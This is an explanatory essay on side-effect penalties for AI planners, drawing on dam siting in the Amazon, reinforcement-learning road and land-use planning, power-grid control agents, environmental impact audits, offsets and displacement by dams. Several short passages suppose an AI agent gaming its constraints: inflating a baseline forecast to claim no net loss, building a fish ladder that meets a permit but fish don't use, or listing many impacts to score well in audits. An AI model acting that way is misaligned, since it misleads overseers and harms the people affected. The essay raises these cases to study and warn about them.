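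The other four harms ended up much closer to the best case, so the benefit of planning all the dams together depends on which harm people care about. The imaginary planner in the comparison also has today's maps and a list of every site proposed since 1914. Real planners in 1914 had neither, so the comparison probably overstates what they could have achieved.

Choosing dams carefully can also reduce other harms, including on other rivers. In Almeida and colleagues' model, a well-chosen set of new Amazon dams with 15,000 megawatts of capacity emits less than 25 kg of greenhouse gases per megawatt-hour, while a badly chosen, equally large set can emit as much as fossil fuels. They also cite a study of a large Mekong tributary, where building dams project by project used only 50% of the hydropower potential and trapped more than 90% of the river's sand. Planners could have used 70% of the potential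 while trapping 20% of the sand.

### How the list of harms changes the answer

The best dams for limiting one harm are often among the worst for limiting another. Building high in the Andes, far from the river mouth, is best for keeping the Amazon's rivers connected. But the Andes also supply most of the river's nutrient-rich sediment, so protecting sediment means avoiding those sites. Flecker and colleagues found that about 60% of the proposed dams appear in every best set for limiting some harms and in none of the best sets for limiting others.

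The best choice of dams also depends on the area studied. When the analysis covered only the basin of the Tapajós, an eastern tributary of the Amazon, 70 of its 144 proposed dams appeared in at least half of the best sets for sediment. That number rose to 142 when the analysis covered the whole Amazon, because the Tapajós carries little sediment compared with rivers from the Andes. A planner who considered only sediment would therefore concentrate dams in the Tapajós, regardless of how much the people living along it would lose.

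Measuring even one harm on the list requires some of the same decisions as designing an impact penalty. To count a reservoir's emissions, Almeida and colleagues had to estimate what the land would have emitted without a dam. They assumed that 75% of the carbon dioxide and 10% of the methane would have reached the air anyway, and subtracted those amounts. This is an inaction baseline, and it uses a rough average because they didn't know what kind of land every reservoir would cover.

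They also had to choose the period over which to measure the dams' effect on the climate. Methane warms the climate strongly but lasts only about a decade in the air, so dams look worse over a shorter period. Over 100 years, 36% of the proposed lowland dams would meet the study's standard for sustainable electricity. Over 20 years, only 14% would, and about a quarter would probably be worse than coal.

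Some harms are left out because nobody has the data. Flecker and colleagues included only harms they could estimate at every site, and the number of people who would lose their homes isn't one of the five. They say planners need to add social, political and economic objectives, and recommend using the program as a first filter to remove the most damaging projects. One of the researchers, Carla Gomes, made the same point in Mongabay's *AI model shows how Amazon dams can be made less environmentally damaging* (2022), adding that the model can't replace field work with traditional communities.

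Planners can extend the list when they have the data. *Planning with emission models reduces the carbon footprint of new reservoirs*, a study of Myanmar, includes the forest and farmland that each reservoir would flood. The same approach would count the invented valley's lost fields, but not its houses.

### Roads that may not cross a house

Planners can also protect homes with a fixed rule. Zheng, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Road Planning for Slums via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to add roads to maps of four informal settlements in Harare, Cape Town and Mumbai. Between 38% and 59% of the houses and other places there had no road beside them, so ambulances and water pipes couldn't reach them. The program could put roads only in the gaps between houses, so it couldn't demolish a home to earn a higher reward.

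The program adds one short road segment at a time. It earns reward for each place it connects until every place has a road, and then for shortening trips within the settlement. In both stages it loses reward for the length of road it builds. The largest settlement, in Mumbai, had 92 places and 208 possible segments, and the program could build half of those segments. Lower numbers are better in every column.

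| Method, Mumbai | Segments needed to connect every place | Average trip | Total road length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always add the cheapest segment | Never connected them all | – | 19.45 |
| Always add the segment that most improves access | 29 | 1.77 | 25.42 |
| Earlier search method | 43 | 1.61 | 23.00 |
| Learned program | 29 | 1.51 | 22.82 |
| Build every possible segment | – | 1.36 | 49.25 |

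The first two rows again show the weakness of choosing one segment at a time, this time on maps of a real place. Adding the cheapest segment each time used up the budget and left some houses without a road. Adding the most useful segment connected everyone quickly, but cost more and left people with longer trips. The learned program also builds one segment at a time, but it estimates how each choice will affect later ones.

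Zheng and colleagues judged the plans only by the measures in the table, which closely match what they had rewarded. A road's cost depends only on its length, so the width of the gap it runs through doesn't affect the score. If the gap is too narrow for an ambulance, somebody will have to give up part of a house or yard, and the plan won't show it. Planners usually negotiate with the people affected when they add roads. Zheng and colleagues consider this a drawback because it is slow and has to start again in each settlement, but it is also how a planner would learn that a road needs part of someone's property.

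### Laying out a city district

Another study by some of the same researchers took on land use. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning*, had a program place schools, clinics, offices, shops and parks in two districts of Beijing, each covering about 4 square kilometres. The reward for a finished land-use plan was

reward = α × service + ecology

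The service score measures how many kinds of facility residents can reach within 15 minutes on foot or by bike, and the ecology score measures how well parks and green space cover the district. The weight α sets how much services count compared with greenery. With α at 2 and more facilities in the brief, the program's plan scored 0.71 for service and 0.60 for ecology. With α at 0.5 and more parks in the brief, its plan scored 0.43 for service and 0.89 for ecology. A council could compare the two plans to see how much service or green space it would give up with each.

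The program beat eight professional planners on both measures in both districts, and in one district it beat the best planner by 13.6% on service and 15.4% on ecology. These results are less impressive because the program had practised on more than a million plans scored by the same measures. Zheng and colleagues also showed 100 designers ten pairs of plans, each with one by a person and one by the program, and asked them to choose between them without knowing which was which. The designers showed no clear preference in most pairs, but strongly preferred the program's plan in two. Their choices are better evidence than the scores that the plans look sensible to professionals, but the study did not ask residents.

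The program left existing homes in place but treated most other land as vacant, so the reward gave no weight to the shops, clinics and workplaces already there. It also left out rents. A district with better parks and schools may become too expensive for the people who live in it, even if the plan leaves their homes in place. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that real planning has to consider land ownership, segregation and gentrification. They suggest adding planning rules by blocking the program from certain choices, which would work for a rule like "no school on a narrow plot". It is harder to see how this could prevent gentrification, which results from the whole plan and from what people do afterwards.

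### Keeping a power grid running

Unlike dams and roads, which change a place once, a power grid needs decisions all day. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) describes a series of competitions that RTE, the French transmission operator, created to encourage research on automatic control. Entrants wrote agents to run a simulated grid. An agent scored zero if its network failed. Otherwise, it scored well by keeping the lines lightly loaded.

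The main danger in a power grid is overload. Each line can carry only so much power before it overheats and sags. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a line that stays over its limit for too long disconnects automatically. Its power then shifts to other lines and may overload those too, until the failure spreads. An agent can prevent this by adjusting the output of power stations or, at almost no cost, by switching lines on or off or changing the connections inside a substation.

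Doing nothing is unsafe in this case, and Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) measured how unsafe it is in *Learning to Run Power Networks*. They tested agents on a simulated grid with 14 substations, in runs of up to 28 days with a decision every five minutes.

| Agent | Average time before failure | Share of the 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Simple learned agent (DQN) | 7 hours | 1.1% |
| Doing nothing | 3 days | 10.5% |
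| Learned agent that adjusts power stations | 6 days | 20.7% |
| Best learned agent that doesn't plan ahead | 26 days | 91.8% |
| Agent that searches possible futures | 28 days | 98.4% |

An impact penalty with inaction as its baseline would compare every rescue of the grid with letting it fail after three days. But acting can also be worse than inaction, as in the first row, where a poor agent brought the grid down much sooner than it would have failed on its own.

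Successful agents mostly combine the two. Since one of the winners of the first competition introduced the idea in 2019, agents have waited until a line is close to its limit before looking for an action. Zetto and colleagues set this threshold at 98% of the limit in their standard version. Some agents also return the grid to its normal layout once the danger has passed, which is a kind of undoing that people want.

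The simulator enforces many of the operators' limits. In each step, an agent may change only one substation and switch one line, and it must then wait before changing the same equipment again. The run ends if any customer or generator loses its connection. In 2021 the organizers let agents raise an alarm to call for human help. An agent scored better if it warned of a failure in good time and named the right part of the grid, but its alarms were limited so that it couldn't raise them constantly.

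Putting more goals into the reward didn't necessarily help. Zetto and colleagues got their best result by rewarding the agent simply for surviving. With a reward that combined several objectives, the same kind of agent lasted only about 16 days on average. Cutting the available actions from 203 to 82 also worked less well than keeping them all, possibly because it removed actions that could have saved a badly congested grid. An agent that controls a dam's gates could have the same problem if its designers banned every unusual setting and a flood then required one.

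Real transmission networks have thousands of connection points, and the competition simulator handles voltage and the balance between supply and demand automatically. Real operators also usually have to keep the grid secure if any single component fails, which the basic competition rules don't require. Later rounds partly closed this gap by adding an opponent that attacks lines.

Power grids also suit this approach unusually well, because engineers know what counts as a failure, failures happen within hours or days, and an agent can fail thousands of times in simulation before it acts on a real grid.

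### When a harm is missing from the list

People can inspect a list of objectives before the program runs. A fisher who reads that a dam-planning program counts sediment and greenhouse gases can point out that the fishery is missing. The fisher could learn very little from a set of 30 random auxiliary goals, even if those goals happened to protect the fish.

A thorough search can be worse than a careless one when the list of objectives leaves something out. Suppose two possible reservoirs would supply the same amount of water, but one would flood 100 hectares of farmland and two houses, and the other would flood 90 hectares and 40 houses. If the list contains only water and farmland, the second reservoir beats the first, so the program deletes the first and the council never sees the plan that would have spared 38 houses. If the list also includes houses, neither reservoir beats the other,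 and both stay on the frontier.

Language-model agents can run into the same problem when a fixed program scores their plans, as in the CityPlanner test, even if they know that a reservoir would flood houses.

AUP might account for the 40 houses without anyone listing them, but only if some of its auxiliary goals happened to depend on them. An easier precaution is to keep some of the plans that the program would delete by a narrow margin and show them to the people who live at each site. In this example, the deleted reservoir lost by only 10 hectares.

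Adding every harm that anyone mentions also makes it harder to choose a plan. As Flecker and colleagues added criteria, fewer dams appeared consistently in the best sets, and they had to build an interactive display so that people could explore the trade-offs. A council with 20 criteria might find that almost no plan beats any other and still have nearly the whole decision to make.

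## What audits of environmental impact assessments found

Before officials approve a large project, many governments require an environmental impact assessment (EIA), a forecast of its side effects. Researchers have audited finished projects by comparing these forecasts with what happened. Their audits suggest that assessors seldom miss a whole kind of effect but often misjudge the size of the effects they predict. The auditors also found many predictions that they couldn't check.

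### How an assessment works

The details differ between countries, but an assessment of the dams in the invented valley would usually go through these steps:

1. In screening, officials decide whether the project needs an assessment. A dam would, but a garden wall wouldn't.
2. In scoping, assessors choose which effects to study, often after asking local people. A fisher could bring up the fish migration at this point.
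3. Assessors describe the alternatives, such as Dam A, Dam B and leak repair. They include a no-action alternative, which is a forecast of what happens if nobody builds anything.
4. They predict the effects of each alternative.
5. They judge which effects are significant, meaning serious enough to matter to the decision.
6. They propose mitigation in a fixed order: avoid harm, reduce it, restore what the project damages, and offset whatever remains. Choosing Dam B avoids flooding the village, a fish ladder reduces the harm to the fishery, and replanting the quarry restores some habitat. A biodiversity offset then creates or protects habitat elsewhere to make up for the rest.
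7. Officials refuse the project or approve it, usually with conditions.
8. In follow-up, inspectors check that the builders keep to the conditions, and monitoring staff measure the actual effects.

The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has three levels of review, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). Kinds of action that normally have no significant effect need no individual assessment. Actions with minor or unknown effects need a short assessment, and major federal actions with significant effects need a full environmental impact statement.

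### How an assessment resembles an impact penalty

Several of these steps do the same work as parts of the formal methods, but with important differences.

| Step in an assessment | Closest formal counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| No-action alternative | Inaction baseline | Assessors can report the harm of doing nothing, such as more dry summers, while a penalty treats inaction as free of impact |
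| Significance | Deviation measure | Assessors judge effects one by one and can treat benefits differently from harms |
| Permit conditions | Constraints on the plan | A planner can't choose a plan that breaks a constraint, but a builder can break a condition |
| Biodiversity offset | None | Undoing reverses the effect itself, while an offset leaves the damage and adds a benefit elsewhere |

An impact penalty differs most clearly from an environmental impact assessment in its effect on decisions. The penalty lowers Dam A's score, so it can change what the agent builds, while an assessment may have no such effect. NEPA requires federal agencies to consider environmental effects, but according to the Council on Environmental Quality it doesn't require any particular outcome, so an agency could describe the flooded village accurately and still approve Dam A.

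Checking the result is also harder than in a simulation, because nobody can rerun events in a real valley without the dam. The *EIA Training Resource Manual* (2002), a United Nations training guide, recommends monitoring a similar place that the project can't affect. Suppose fish numbers fall by 30% in the dammed river and by 10% in a similar river nearby. The difference suggests that the dam caused about 20 percentage points of the fall, and that something else, such as a dry year, caused the rest. An auditor who only compared the dammed river before and after would attribute the whole 30% to the dam.

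### How often the predictions were right

*Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000) examined 865 predictions from 28 UK projects. The auditors visited the sites, interviewed people and reviewed documents. They could check 488 of the predictions and judged 383 of these (79%) accurate or nearly accurate. They found only six impacts that nobody had predicted.

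Audits with stricter standards found predictions to be less accurate. In the 1980s, auditors in the United States checked 239 predictions from 29 impact statements. They rated few of them wrong, but only 30% were clearly close to what happened, and almost as many passed mainly because they were vague. A 1991 Australian audit included only testable numerical predictions and found an average accuracy of 44%. This figure measures how closely predicted values matched actual ones, so it isn't directly comparable with the UK's 79%, which is a share of predictions.

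The Australian audit also found that predictions were less accurate where impacts turned out worse than predicted (33% on average) than where they were as severe as predicted or milder (53%). Underestimating impacts has the same effect on an impact penalty as lowering its weight. With the original three auxiliary goals (farming, the road and the fishery), the agent chose Dam B over Dam A when λ was above about 0.56. If its forecasts had included only half of each dam's real impact, that threshold would have been about 1.13. An agent with λ = 1 would then have flooded the village, even though that weight was high enough for accurate forecasts.

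Molefe, in *Effective Impact Prediction*, reported higher accuracy for three projects by Eskom, South Africa's largest electricity producer. Two were coal-fired power stations, and the third was a pumped-storage scheme, which stores energy by pumping water from a lower reservoir to an upper one. Of the 47 impacts that assessors predicted, 40 (85%) occurred. The assessors missed four others: pools of dirty water that might seep into the ground, the spread of polluted surface water, silt in storm drains, and air pollution from spilled ash. Earlier South African audits had found 66% accuracy for a shopping mall and 69.6% for projects in two provinces.

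But Molefe counted a prediction as accurate if the impact occurred at all. An assessor who predicted soil erosion would get the same credit whether the site lost a little soil or a whole hillside. To calculate a penalty for side effects, an agent has to predict how large they will be. If its model predicts "some flooding" for both dams, that prediction gives it no reason to prefer Dam B.

The audit covered only construction and left out social impacts, which would have taken much more research. Molefe didn't visit the sites, and relied on Eskom's outside auditors, aerial photographs and interviews with two environmental staff at each project. One of the seven predictions that apparently failed concerned water use by a pollution-control process that hadn't started.

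Molefe suggests that assessors may list many impacts to lower the risk of leaving one out. That is sensible if the list is a set of things to watch for. But an agent that subtracted a penalty for every item would be more likely to build nothing.

### Why auditors can't test so many predictions

The UK auditors could not check 377 of the 865 predictions (44%), mainly because of missing data, vague wording and timing. The 79% therefore describes only the predictions they could check. Across all 865, the figure would be 44% (383 predictions) if every unchecked prediction was wrong and 88% if every one was right.

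The true figure is probably below 79%, because the predictions that are easy to check may also be easy to get right. An assessor can forecast construction noise based on similar sites, and anyone with a meter can check the forecast within months. The decline of a fishery is harder to forecast and could take decades to measure. The *EIA Training Resource Manual* gives a similar example, repeated low doses of heavy metals, whose effects take a long time to appear.

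The manual lists other obstacles. If nobody counted the fish before construction, auditors can learn little from a count afterwards. And if engineers make the dam five metres taller after the assessment, the prediction no longer applies to the dam that was built.

A vague prediction can be left out of an audit, or can pass because many outcomes fit it. "The dam may affect fish" is true whether one fish dies or all of them do. EIANZ, a professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, says vague and unverifiable statements are common. It also says assessors tend not to state how uncertain they are, sometimes because they want to appear confident and avoid being challenged.

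Some biases make assessors look worse than they are. If an assessor warns that chemicals could spill into a river, and the builders prevent a spill by taking precautions, an audit like Molefe's counts the warning as a failed prediction, just as it would a false alarm.

Auditors can count only the impacts that somebody noticed, so the low counts of unpredicted impacts, six in the UK and four in South Africa, exclude any effects that nobody monitored. EIANZ agrees that assessors rarely miss an impact entirely, but says they often overestimate or underestimate impacts. If so, misjudging the size of known harms may be a bigger problem for dam planners than overlooking harms, although research on side effects has mostly focused on overlooked harms.

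Better follow-up would settle some of this, but critics have often found it neglected in official practice, as Pinto, Morrison-Saunders and colleagues report in *Distilling and applying criteria for best practice EIA follow-up*. Academics, rather than officials, carry out most audits, and each audit uses its own method, so averaging their scores would be a mistake.

Developers could make their predictions testable with little extra work by including an amount, a place and a date, as in "In the tenth year, at least 85% as many adult fish will pass the site as before construction." The council would then also know when to act if the prediction failed.

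### Bird deaths at Spanish wind farms

Ferrer, de Lucas and colleagues had much better data than most auditors for *Weak relationship between risk assessment studies and recorded mortality in wind farms*. Observers had spent more than 7,000 hours counting birds at 53 proposed sites near the Strait of Gibraltar, on one of Europe's main migration routes. Officials approved 20 sites and refused 33. Once the 20 farms were running, searchers checked around all 252 turbines every day and found 596 dead birds. The forecast and the outcome were both numbers, so nobody had to judge whether a vague prediction had come true.

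Reuters Events' *Avian mortality* reports that wind companies in the area paid for the research because they were worried about the number of birds dying at farms that had passed their assessments.

The bird counts were almost useless for predicting deaths, since the number of birds crossing a site per hour explained only 0.04% of the variation in deaths per turbine. Officials had also used two risk indexes. One combined the number of birds with the share flying at blade height and the shares of species that were endangered or prone to collisions. The other used the number of nests nearby and their distance. Neither index was significantly related to deaths, and some of the sites that had looked safest had some of the highest death rates.

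Ferrer and colleagues argue that the assessors wrongly assumed that deaths rise in proportion to the number of birds. Large soaring birds follow air currents shaped by the land, so a turbine in the wrong place can kill many birds in an area where few fly. Deaths of birds of prey varied about twice as much between turbines on the same wind farm as between wind farms. The assessors had studied whole sites because nobody had yet decided where each turbine would stand.

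A penalty based on the number of birds near a wind farm would have the same flaw, and a general measure of change for a whole valley might too. If fish use one channel, moving a dam's outlet by 50 metres could matter more to the fishery than choosing a different valley.

Forecasts for a single species did a little better. Vulture counts explained 14% of the variation in vulture deaths, and kestrel counts explained the same share of kestrel deaths, but neither result was statistically significant. Combining many species seems to have hidden what little information the counts contained. Designers of deviation measures face a similar choice when they decide whether to combine many kinds of change into one number.

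The study can't show how many birds would have died at the refused sites. Those sites averaged 46 birds an hour, compared with 31 at the approved ones, so officials may have prevented deaths by refusing them. Ferrer and colleagues reply that the counts of vultures and kestrels overlapped substantially between the two groups, and that the approved farms still had one of the highest death rates on record. Their reply is fair, but 20 farms is a small sample. By a standard calculation, the true correlation between birds counted and birds killed could be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.43. The counts might therefore have had some predictive value, though much less than officials needed to choose sites.

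### Whether offsets replace what a project destroys

Mitigation might still limit the damage when forecasts are poor. Many policies aim for "no net loss", meaning that developers avoid, reduce and repair what harm they can, then offset the rest. In *The global extent of biodiversity offset implementation under no net loss policies*, Bull and Strange counted 12,983 offset projects in 37 countries, covering roughly 154,000 square kilometres.

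Few biodiversity offsets have published results. *The ecological outcomes of biodiversity offsets under "no net loss" policies* (zu Ermgassen, Baker and colleagues, 2019) searched 15,715 articles and found only 32 studies that reported outcomes. These covered about 2% of the known area of offsets. About a third of the policies and individual offsets were reported to have achieved no net loss, mostly in wetlands. Around two thirds of the world's offsets are in forests, but none of the four studies of forest habitats or species found that offsets had achieved no net loss.

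The review also found no evidence that offsets succeeded when they protected existing habitat. One programme in New South Wales protected about 83,000 hectares to make up for damage to about 22,000, but still fell short of no net loss.

Such offsets depend on a forecast of what would have happened to the protected land. Suppose a developer clears 100 hectares of forest and protects 400 hectares elsewhere, where loggers would otherwise have cleared 10%. The offset saves 40 hectares, so the net loss is 60. The developer would have to protect 1,000 hectares to offset the full loss. A developer who claims that loggers would have cleared 25% can report no net loss without saving any more forest. Critics of offsetting have warned about this kind of manipulation. An agent that had to meet a no-net-loss constraint would have a similar reason to prefer a forecast of more clearing on the land it protects.

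The most commonly reported reason for success in these studies was that the offset was much larger than the damaged area. But most studies measured success by area, so a larger offset would have scored better almost by definition, even though a hectare of new wetland may support far less wildlife than the hectare it replaces.

Following the rules doesn't guarantee the intended outcome either. US wetland policy requires replacement sites to meet set ecological standards, but not to work as well as the wetlands they replace. As zu Ermgassen and colleagues point out, a developer could comply fully and still leave a net loss. An AI planner's constraints could have the same gap. For example, if a permit requires a fish ladder of a certain size, the agent can comply by building one that fish don't use.

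An offset may also help people other than those who were harmed. New spawning grounds on another river could keep the region's fish numbers up, but they wouldn't give the valley's fishers their catch back.

### Effects that build up across projects

Between 1991 and 1997, builders created a site of about 1,250 hectares for Hong Kong's airport at Chek Lap Kok, along with a new town and 34 kilometres of road and rail links. According to the *EIA Training Resource Manual*, an audit found that predictions of the project's environmental effects were reasonably accurate except for cumulative effects, the combined effects of many projects or actions.

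The same audit also found more ordinary failures. Some impacts were worse than the forecast's worst case, including the rate at which contractors dumped mud. The site's first water-monitoring network was inadequate and had to be moved. Some of the assessment's recommendations were left out of the building contracts, and engineers changed the design so much that parts of the mitigation had to be renegotiated.

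Assessors can easily miss cumulative effects because they usually judge the significance of one project at a time. Each of the six dams on the invented river could pass its own assessment, with every forecast correct, even though together they stop most of the fish.

Follow-up can also miss the combined effects of several developments. Pinto and colleagues draw on professional guidelines, which warn that checking projects individually can only partly address these effects. The guidelines suggest studying a whole area instead, as Flecker and colleagues did in the Amazon basin.

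### Where a project's effects end

A court case about a railway concerned how many of these wider effects the law requires an agency to consider. The US Surface Transportation Board had approved an 88-mile line to carry oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, environmental groups and a Colorado county argued that the board hadn't examined the line's effects closely enough. An appeals court agreed that the board should have considered more of the activity upstream and downstream of the railway, such as drilling and refining.

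The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 29 May 2025. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the Court held that NEPA didn't require the board to consider the effects of projects separate in time or place from the railway, and that courts must give agencies substantial deference when reviewing such assessments. All eight justices who took part agreed on the result, but The Volokh Conspiracy's *Supreme Court Narrows Scope of NEPA Review* (2025) notes that they split 5–3 over what the appeals court had done wrong.

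Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion gives practical reasons for a narrow boundary. The board had no authority over the other projects, and other people would decide whether to start them. He also argued that burdensome reviews had made infrastructure more expensive and had stopped some projects. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the outcome, but SCOTUSblog reports that she criticised the majority for relying on policy considerations.

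One argument against reviewing only the railway is that it was meant to increase oil traffic, so the increase was not a remote accident. If each agency studies only the project it is responsible for, the reviews of the railway, the wells and the refineries could each be accurate, but there may be no review of their combined effects.

A project's own indirect effects can still count, so a dam's harm to fish many miles downriver would remain part of its assessment. New housing that depends on the dam's water, or the next town's dam, would be easier to leave out. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* explains that a court can send a faulty assessment back for more work without cancelling the project's approval in the meantime.

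The federal government has since moved in the same direction. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews* reports that in September 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality issued guidance that agencies need only consider the "proposed action at hand". On 8 January 2026 the council finalized its removal of the regulations that had guided all federal agencies since 1978, because it had concluded that it had no authority to bind them. The law itself still requires agencies to study feasible alternatives. But the law firm Pillsbury notes that Congress is considering further changes and that each agency now works mainly from its own procedures. Two agencies could therefore draw the boundary of a review differently for the same river.

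The designer of an impact penalty has to draw this boundary too. If the agent is penalized for everything that other people do because of its dam, there may be no penalty weight at which it chooses Dam B. But it can ignore consequences it correctly predicts if it is penalized only for what it does itself. One compromise would be to exclude other people's projects from the penalty but require the agent to report any it expects its plan to cause. The council could then decide whether new housing was a benefit, a harm or someone else's responsibility.

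### Language models as assessors' assistants

Environmental impact statements are long, so language models are an obvious tool for searching them. *Benchmarking LLMs for Environmental Review and Permitting* (2024) introduces NEPAQuAD, a test in which each item has a question about an environmental review, the correct answer and the passage that supports it. Experts on the US National Environmental Policy Act produced the items with GPT-4. An accompanying program, MAPLE, gives models different kinds of context with each question and grades their answers.

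A model that did well on this test could help a villager find information about their road in a thousand-page statement. It might not be good at predicting how a dam affects fish, because the test's correct answers come from the documents rather than from observations of rivers. If the original assessors were wrong about the fish, a model could be marked correct for repeating their mistake.

The audits suggest a better test, in which researchers would give a model the information that assessors had before construction, ask for numerical forecasts, and compare them with later measurements. They would have to choose projects whose results weren't in the model's training data. The Spanish wind farms would suit this test well, because searchers recorded deaths at individual turbines. No one appears to have published such a test.

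AI models could be useful sooner for checking assessments. A model could flag each prediction that lacks an amount, place or date so that assessors can add the missing detail before officials approve the project. It could also compare the assessments of every dam on a river and list the effects the dams share.

A model writing an impact assessment can list hundreds of plausible impacts in minutes, and many of them will occur in some form. The assessment would then score well in an audit that checks only whether predicted impacts occurred, even though the long list would not help the council choose between Dam A and Dam B.

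### Why assessments can help when forecasts are poor

A forecast can be far off and still lead to the right choice. Suppose assessors predict that Dam A will reduce a fishery's fish by 50% and Dam B by 20%, and the real losses would be 80% and 40%. Both predictions are far too low, but Dam B is still the better choice. A council comparing designs needs a correct ranking more than accurate numbers. The wind-farm result is so discouraging because the bird counts didn't even rank the approved sites correctly.

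Assessments can also change a project before anyone tests the forecasts. At one of Eskom's power stations, workers moved protected trees before construction began. Eskom also manages the land around its pumped-storage reservoirs as a conservation area. Auditors inspect the projects two to four times a year, and environmental staff told Molefe that work stops when a project lacks a permit or fails to meet a standard. The most recent inspections had found 96.9% to 100% compliance with the conditions of approval.

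Eskom's projects are a favourable case for impact assessment. They have large budgets and attract much public attention, and most of the evidence about them comes from the company's own staff and the auditors it hires. Some of the changes might have happened without an assessment.

Mitigation costs may also push developers towards better designs. zu Ermgassen and colleagues mention the argument that having to arrange and pay for offsets can make avoiding the damage more attractive. For example, a developer might move a road to avoid buying an offset, which leaves a wetland undrained. An audit of predictions doesn't count this benefit, and a review of offsets doesn't either, because there is no offset to study.

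Researchers could look for this benefit by comparing the first design that a developer submits with the one that officials approve, and estimating the harm from each. This comparison would miss designs that developers drop before submitting them because they expect officials to refuse. Researchers would also need a way to count the harm done when the process delays or stops useful projects, which was Justice Kavanaugh's complaint. For example, if a town waits an extra ten years for Dam B, no audit of the finished dam would include the ten additional dry summers.

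## What happened to communities moved for large projects

Molefe's audit left out social impacts, and the Amazon dam studies didn't count the people who would lose their homes. Other researchers have followed communities that were moved for large projects, mostly dams. Their work is probably the best test of whether planners can foresee harm to a settlement and whether anyone can repair it afterwards.

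### How many people had to move

The fullest account is the World Commission on Dams' *Dams and Development* (2000). The commission grew out of a 1997 workshop that the World Bank co-sponsored, and its members ranged from an activist who opposed a large dam to the head of an engineering company. They estimated that large dams had displaced 40 to 80 million people, a wide range because governments kept poor counts.

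More people usually had to move than planners expected. In projects that the World Bank funded, the number was 47% higher than the estimate made when the Bank appraised them. In the commission's own survey of dams, it was 35% higher, and the commissioners thought the true gap was larger because the data were so poor.

Forecasts of displacement were wrong by very different amounts at different dams. A council therefore couldn't rely on them to tell which of two dams would displace more people, as it could if every forecast were 47% too low. In 1979 a tribunal expected India's Sardar Sarovar dam to displace about 39,700 people. By 2000 the official estimate was 205,000, and the project's canals had displaced at least 157,000 more. At Thailand's Pak Mun dam, officials counted 241 families that would have to move when construction began in 1991. Another 1,459 households eventually had to move,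 and 6,204 households received interim compensation for lost fishing.

A reservoir's size is only a rough guide to whether people will have to move. In the same survey, 82% of dams with reservoirs larger than 100 square kilometres displaced people, but so did 26% of those with reservoirs smaller than 1 square kilometre.

One cause of undercounting is that planners counted only the people displaced by the reservoir and overlooked those displaced by the rest of the project. The Sardar Sarovar figures left out people who had to move because of measures meant to make up for the dam's side effects. Some had to move for a wildlife sanctuary, and others had to make room for families the dam had displaced.

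Officials also tended to count and compensate only people with legal title to their land, which excluded tenants, labourers and many indigenous people. About a fifth of the people who had to move for Thailand's Kao Laem dam were ethnic Karen, and officials considered them ineligible for resettlement because they had no residence permits.

The largest group missing from counts of displaced people is probably those who keep their homes but lose their livelihoods. Colombia's Urrá 1 dam displaced 12,000 people and severely affected more than 60,000 fishermen downstream. The Manantali dam on the Senegal River cut off 500,000 to 800,000 people from productive floodplains. *Dams Cutting Off 400 Million People From Food and Income* (Minard, 2010) gives a worldwide estimate five to ten times the commission's figure for displaced people, though any total must rest on many assumptions.

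Engineers at Pak Mun tried to protect the fishery with a fish pass. They copied a design for trout and salmon, which leap up mountain streams. Some migrating fish in the Mekong are up to two metres long and couldn't fit through the pass's 15 by 20 centimetre slots.

Part of the growth in these counts may have occurred because populations grow during a long project and an offer of compensation gives people a reason to come forward. These causes can't explain all of it, since the Thai government accepted the damage to fishing only after long protests.

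An agent that counted roofs in satellite images would avoid some of these errors but repeat the most serious one. It could find every house in the valley without identifying who fishes below the dam or grazes goats on common land.

### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Later reviews found that the World Bank often didn't know what had happened to people after they moved. Specialists examined the documents of 59 projects for the Bank's *Involuntary Resettlement Portfolio Review* (2014), a draft internal study, and asked project staff for more information where needed.

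| Outcome | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unknown | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation for land and other assets | 41 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Relocation | 15 | 2 | 27 | 15 |
| Restoring incomes | 17 | 2 | 24 | 16 |

Reviewers could judge whether incomes had recovered in only 19 of the 43 projects where the question applied, and they rated the result satisfactory in 17 of those 19 (89%). Because the outcomes of the other 24 are unknown, the true share of satisfactory results across all 43 could be anywhere from 40% to 95%. The compensation ratings look more complete, but the documents mostly recorded whether people had received payments and seldom whether the payments were enough.

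The scale of lost income also became less clear as projects went on. It was unclear in the resettlement plans for 9 of the 59 projects, and in the documents from the construction period for 24.

According to Human Rights Watch (2015), earlier reviews estimated that World Bank projects affected 750,000 people in 1985 and 2.5 million in 1993. By 2014 the reviewers couldn't give a number, although the share of projects that required resettlement had risen from 8% in 1993 to 29% in 2009. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, found in its own count that Bank projects had physically or economically displaced more than 3 million people between 2004 and 2013.

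Missing records would be dangerous for an agent that learns from outcomes. In Overman and Bayati's method, every harmless result lowers the penalty weight. If the system counted a missing report as a harmless result, the agent would become less cautious after each project where nobody followed up with the people harmed.

### What people lose besides their houses

The World Bank's *Resettlement and development* reviewed every Bank project with resettlement between 1986 and 1993. Its task force, led by the Bank sociologist Michael Cernea, estimated that dams, roads and urban projects were displacing about 10 million people a year. In *Eight Main Risks*, Cernea (1996) compared many field studies and found the same eight ways in which displaced people become poor.

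| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Landlessness | After moving for Kenya's Kiambere dam, farmers had 6 hectares on average instead of 13, and family income fell by 82% |
| Joblessness | Unemployment was 17% in communities resettled for the Yacyretá dam, between Argentina and Paraguay, far above the general rate |
| Homelessness | Only 200 of 881 families displaced by a Mauritanian irrigation project rebuilt their houses |
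| Marginalization (a slide to a lower economic position) | Most people displaced by Nepal's Kulekhani dam were worse off, partly because their new land was less productive |
| Illness and death | Around Ghana's Akosombo reservoir, the share of people with the parasitic disease schistosomiasis rose from 1.8% to 75% of adults living by the lake |
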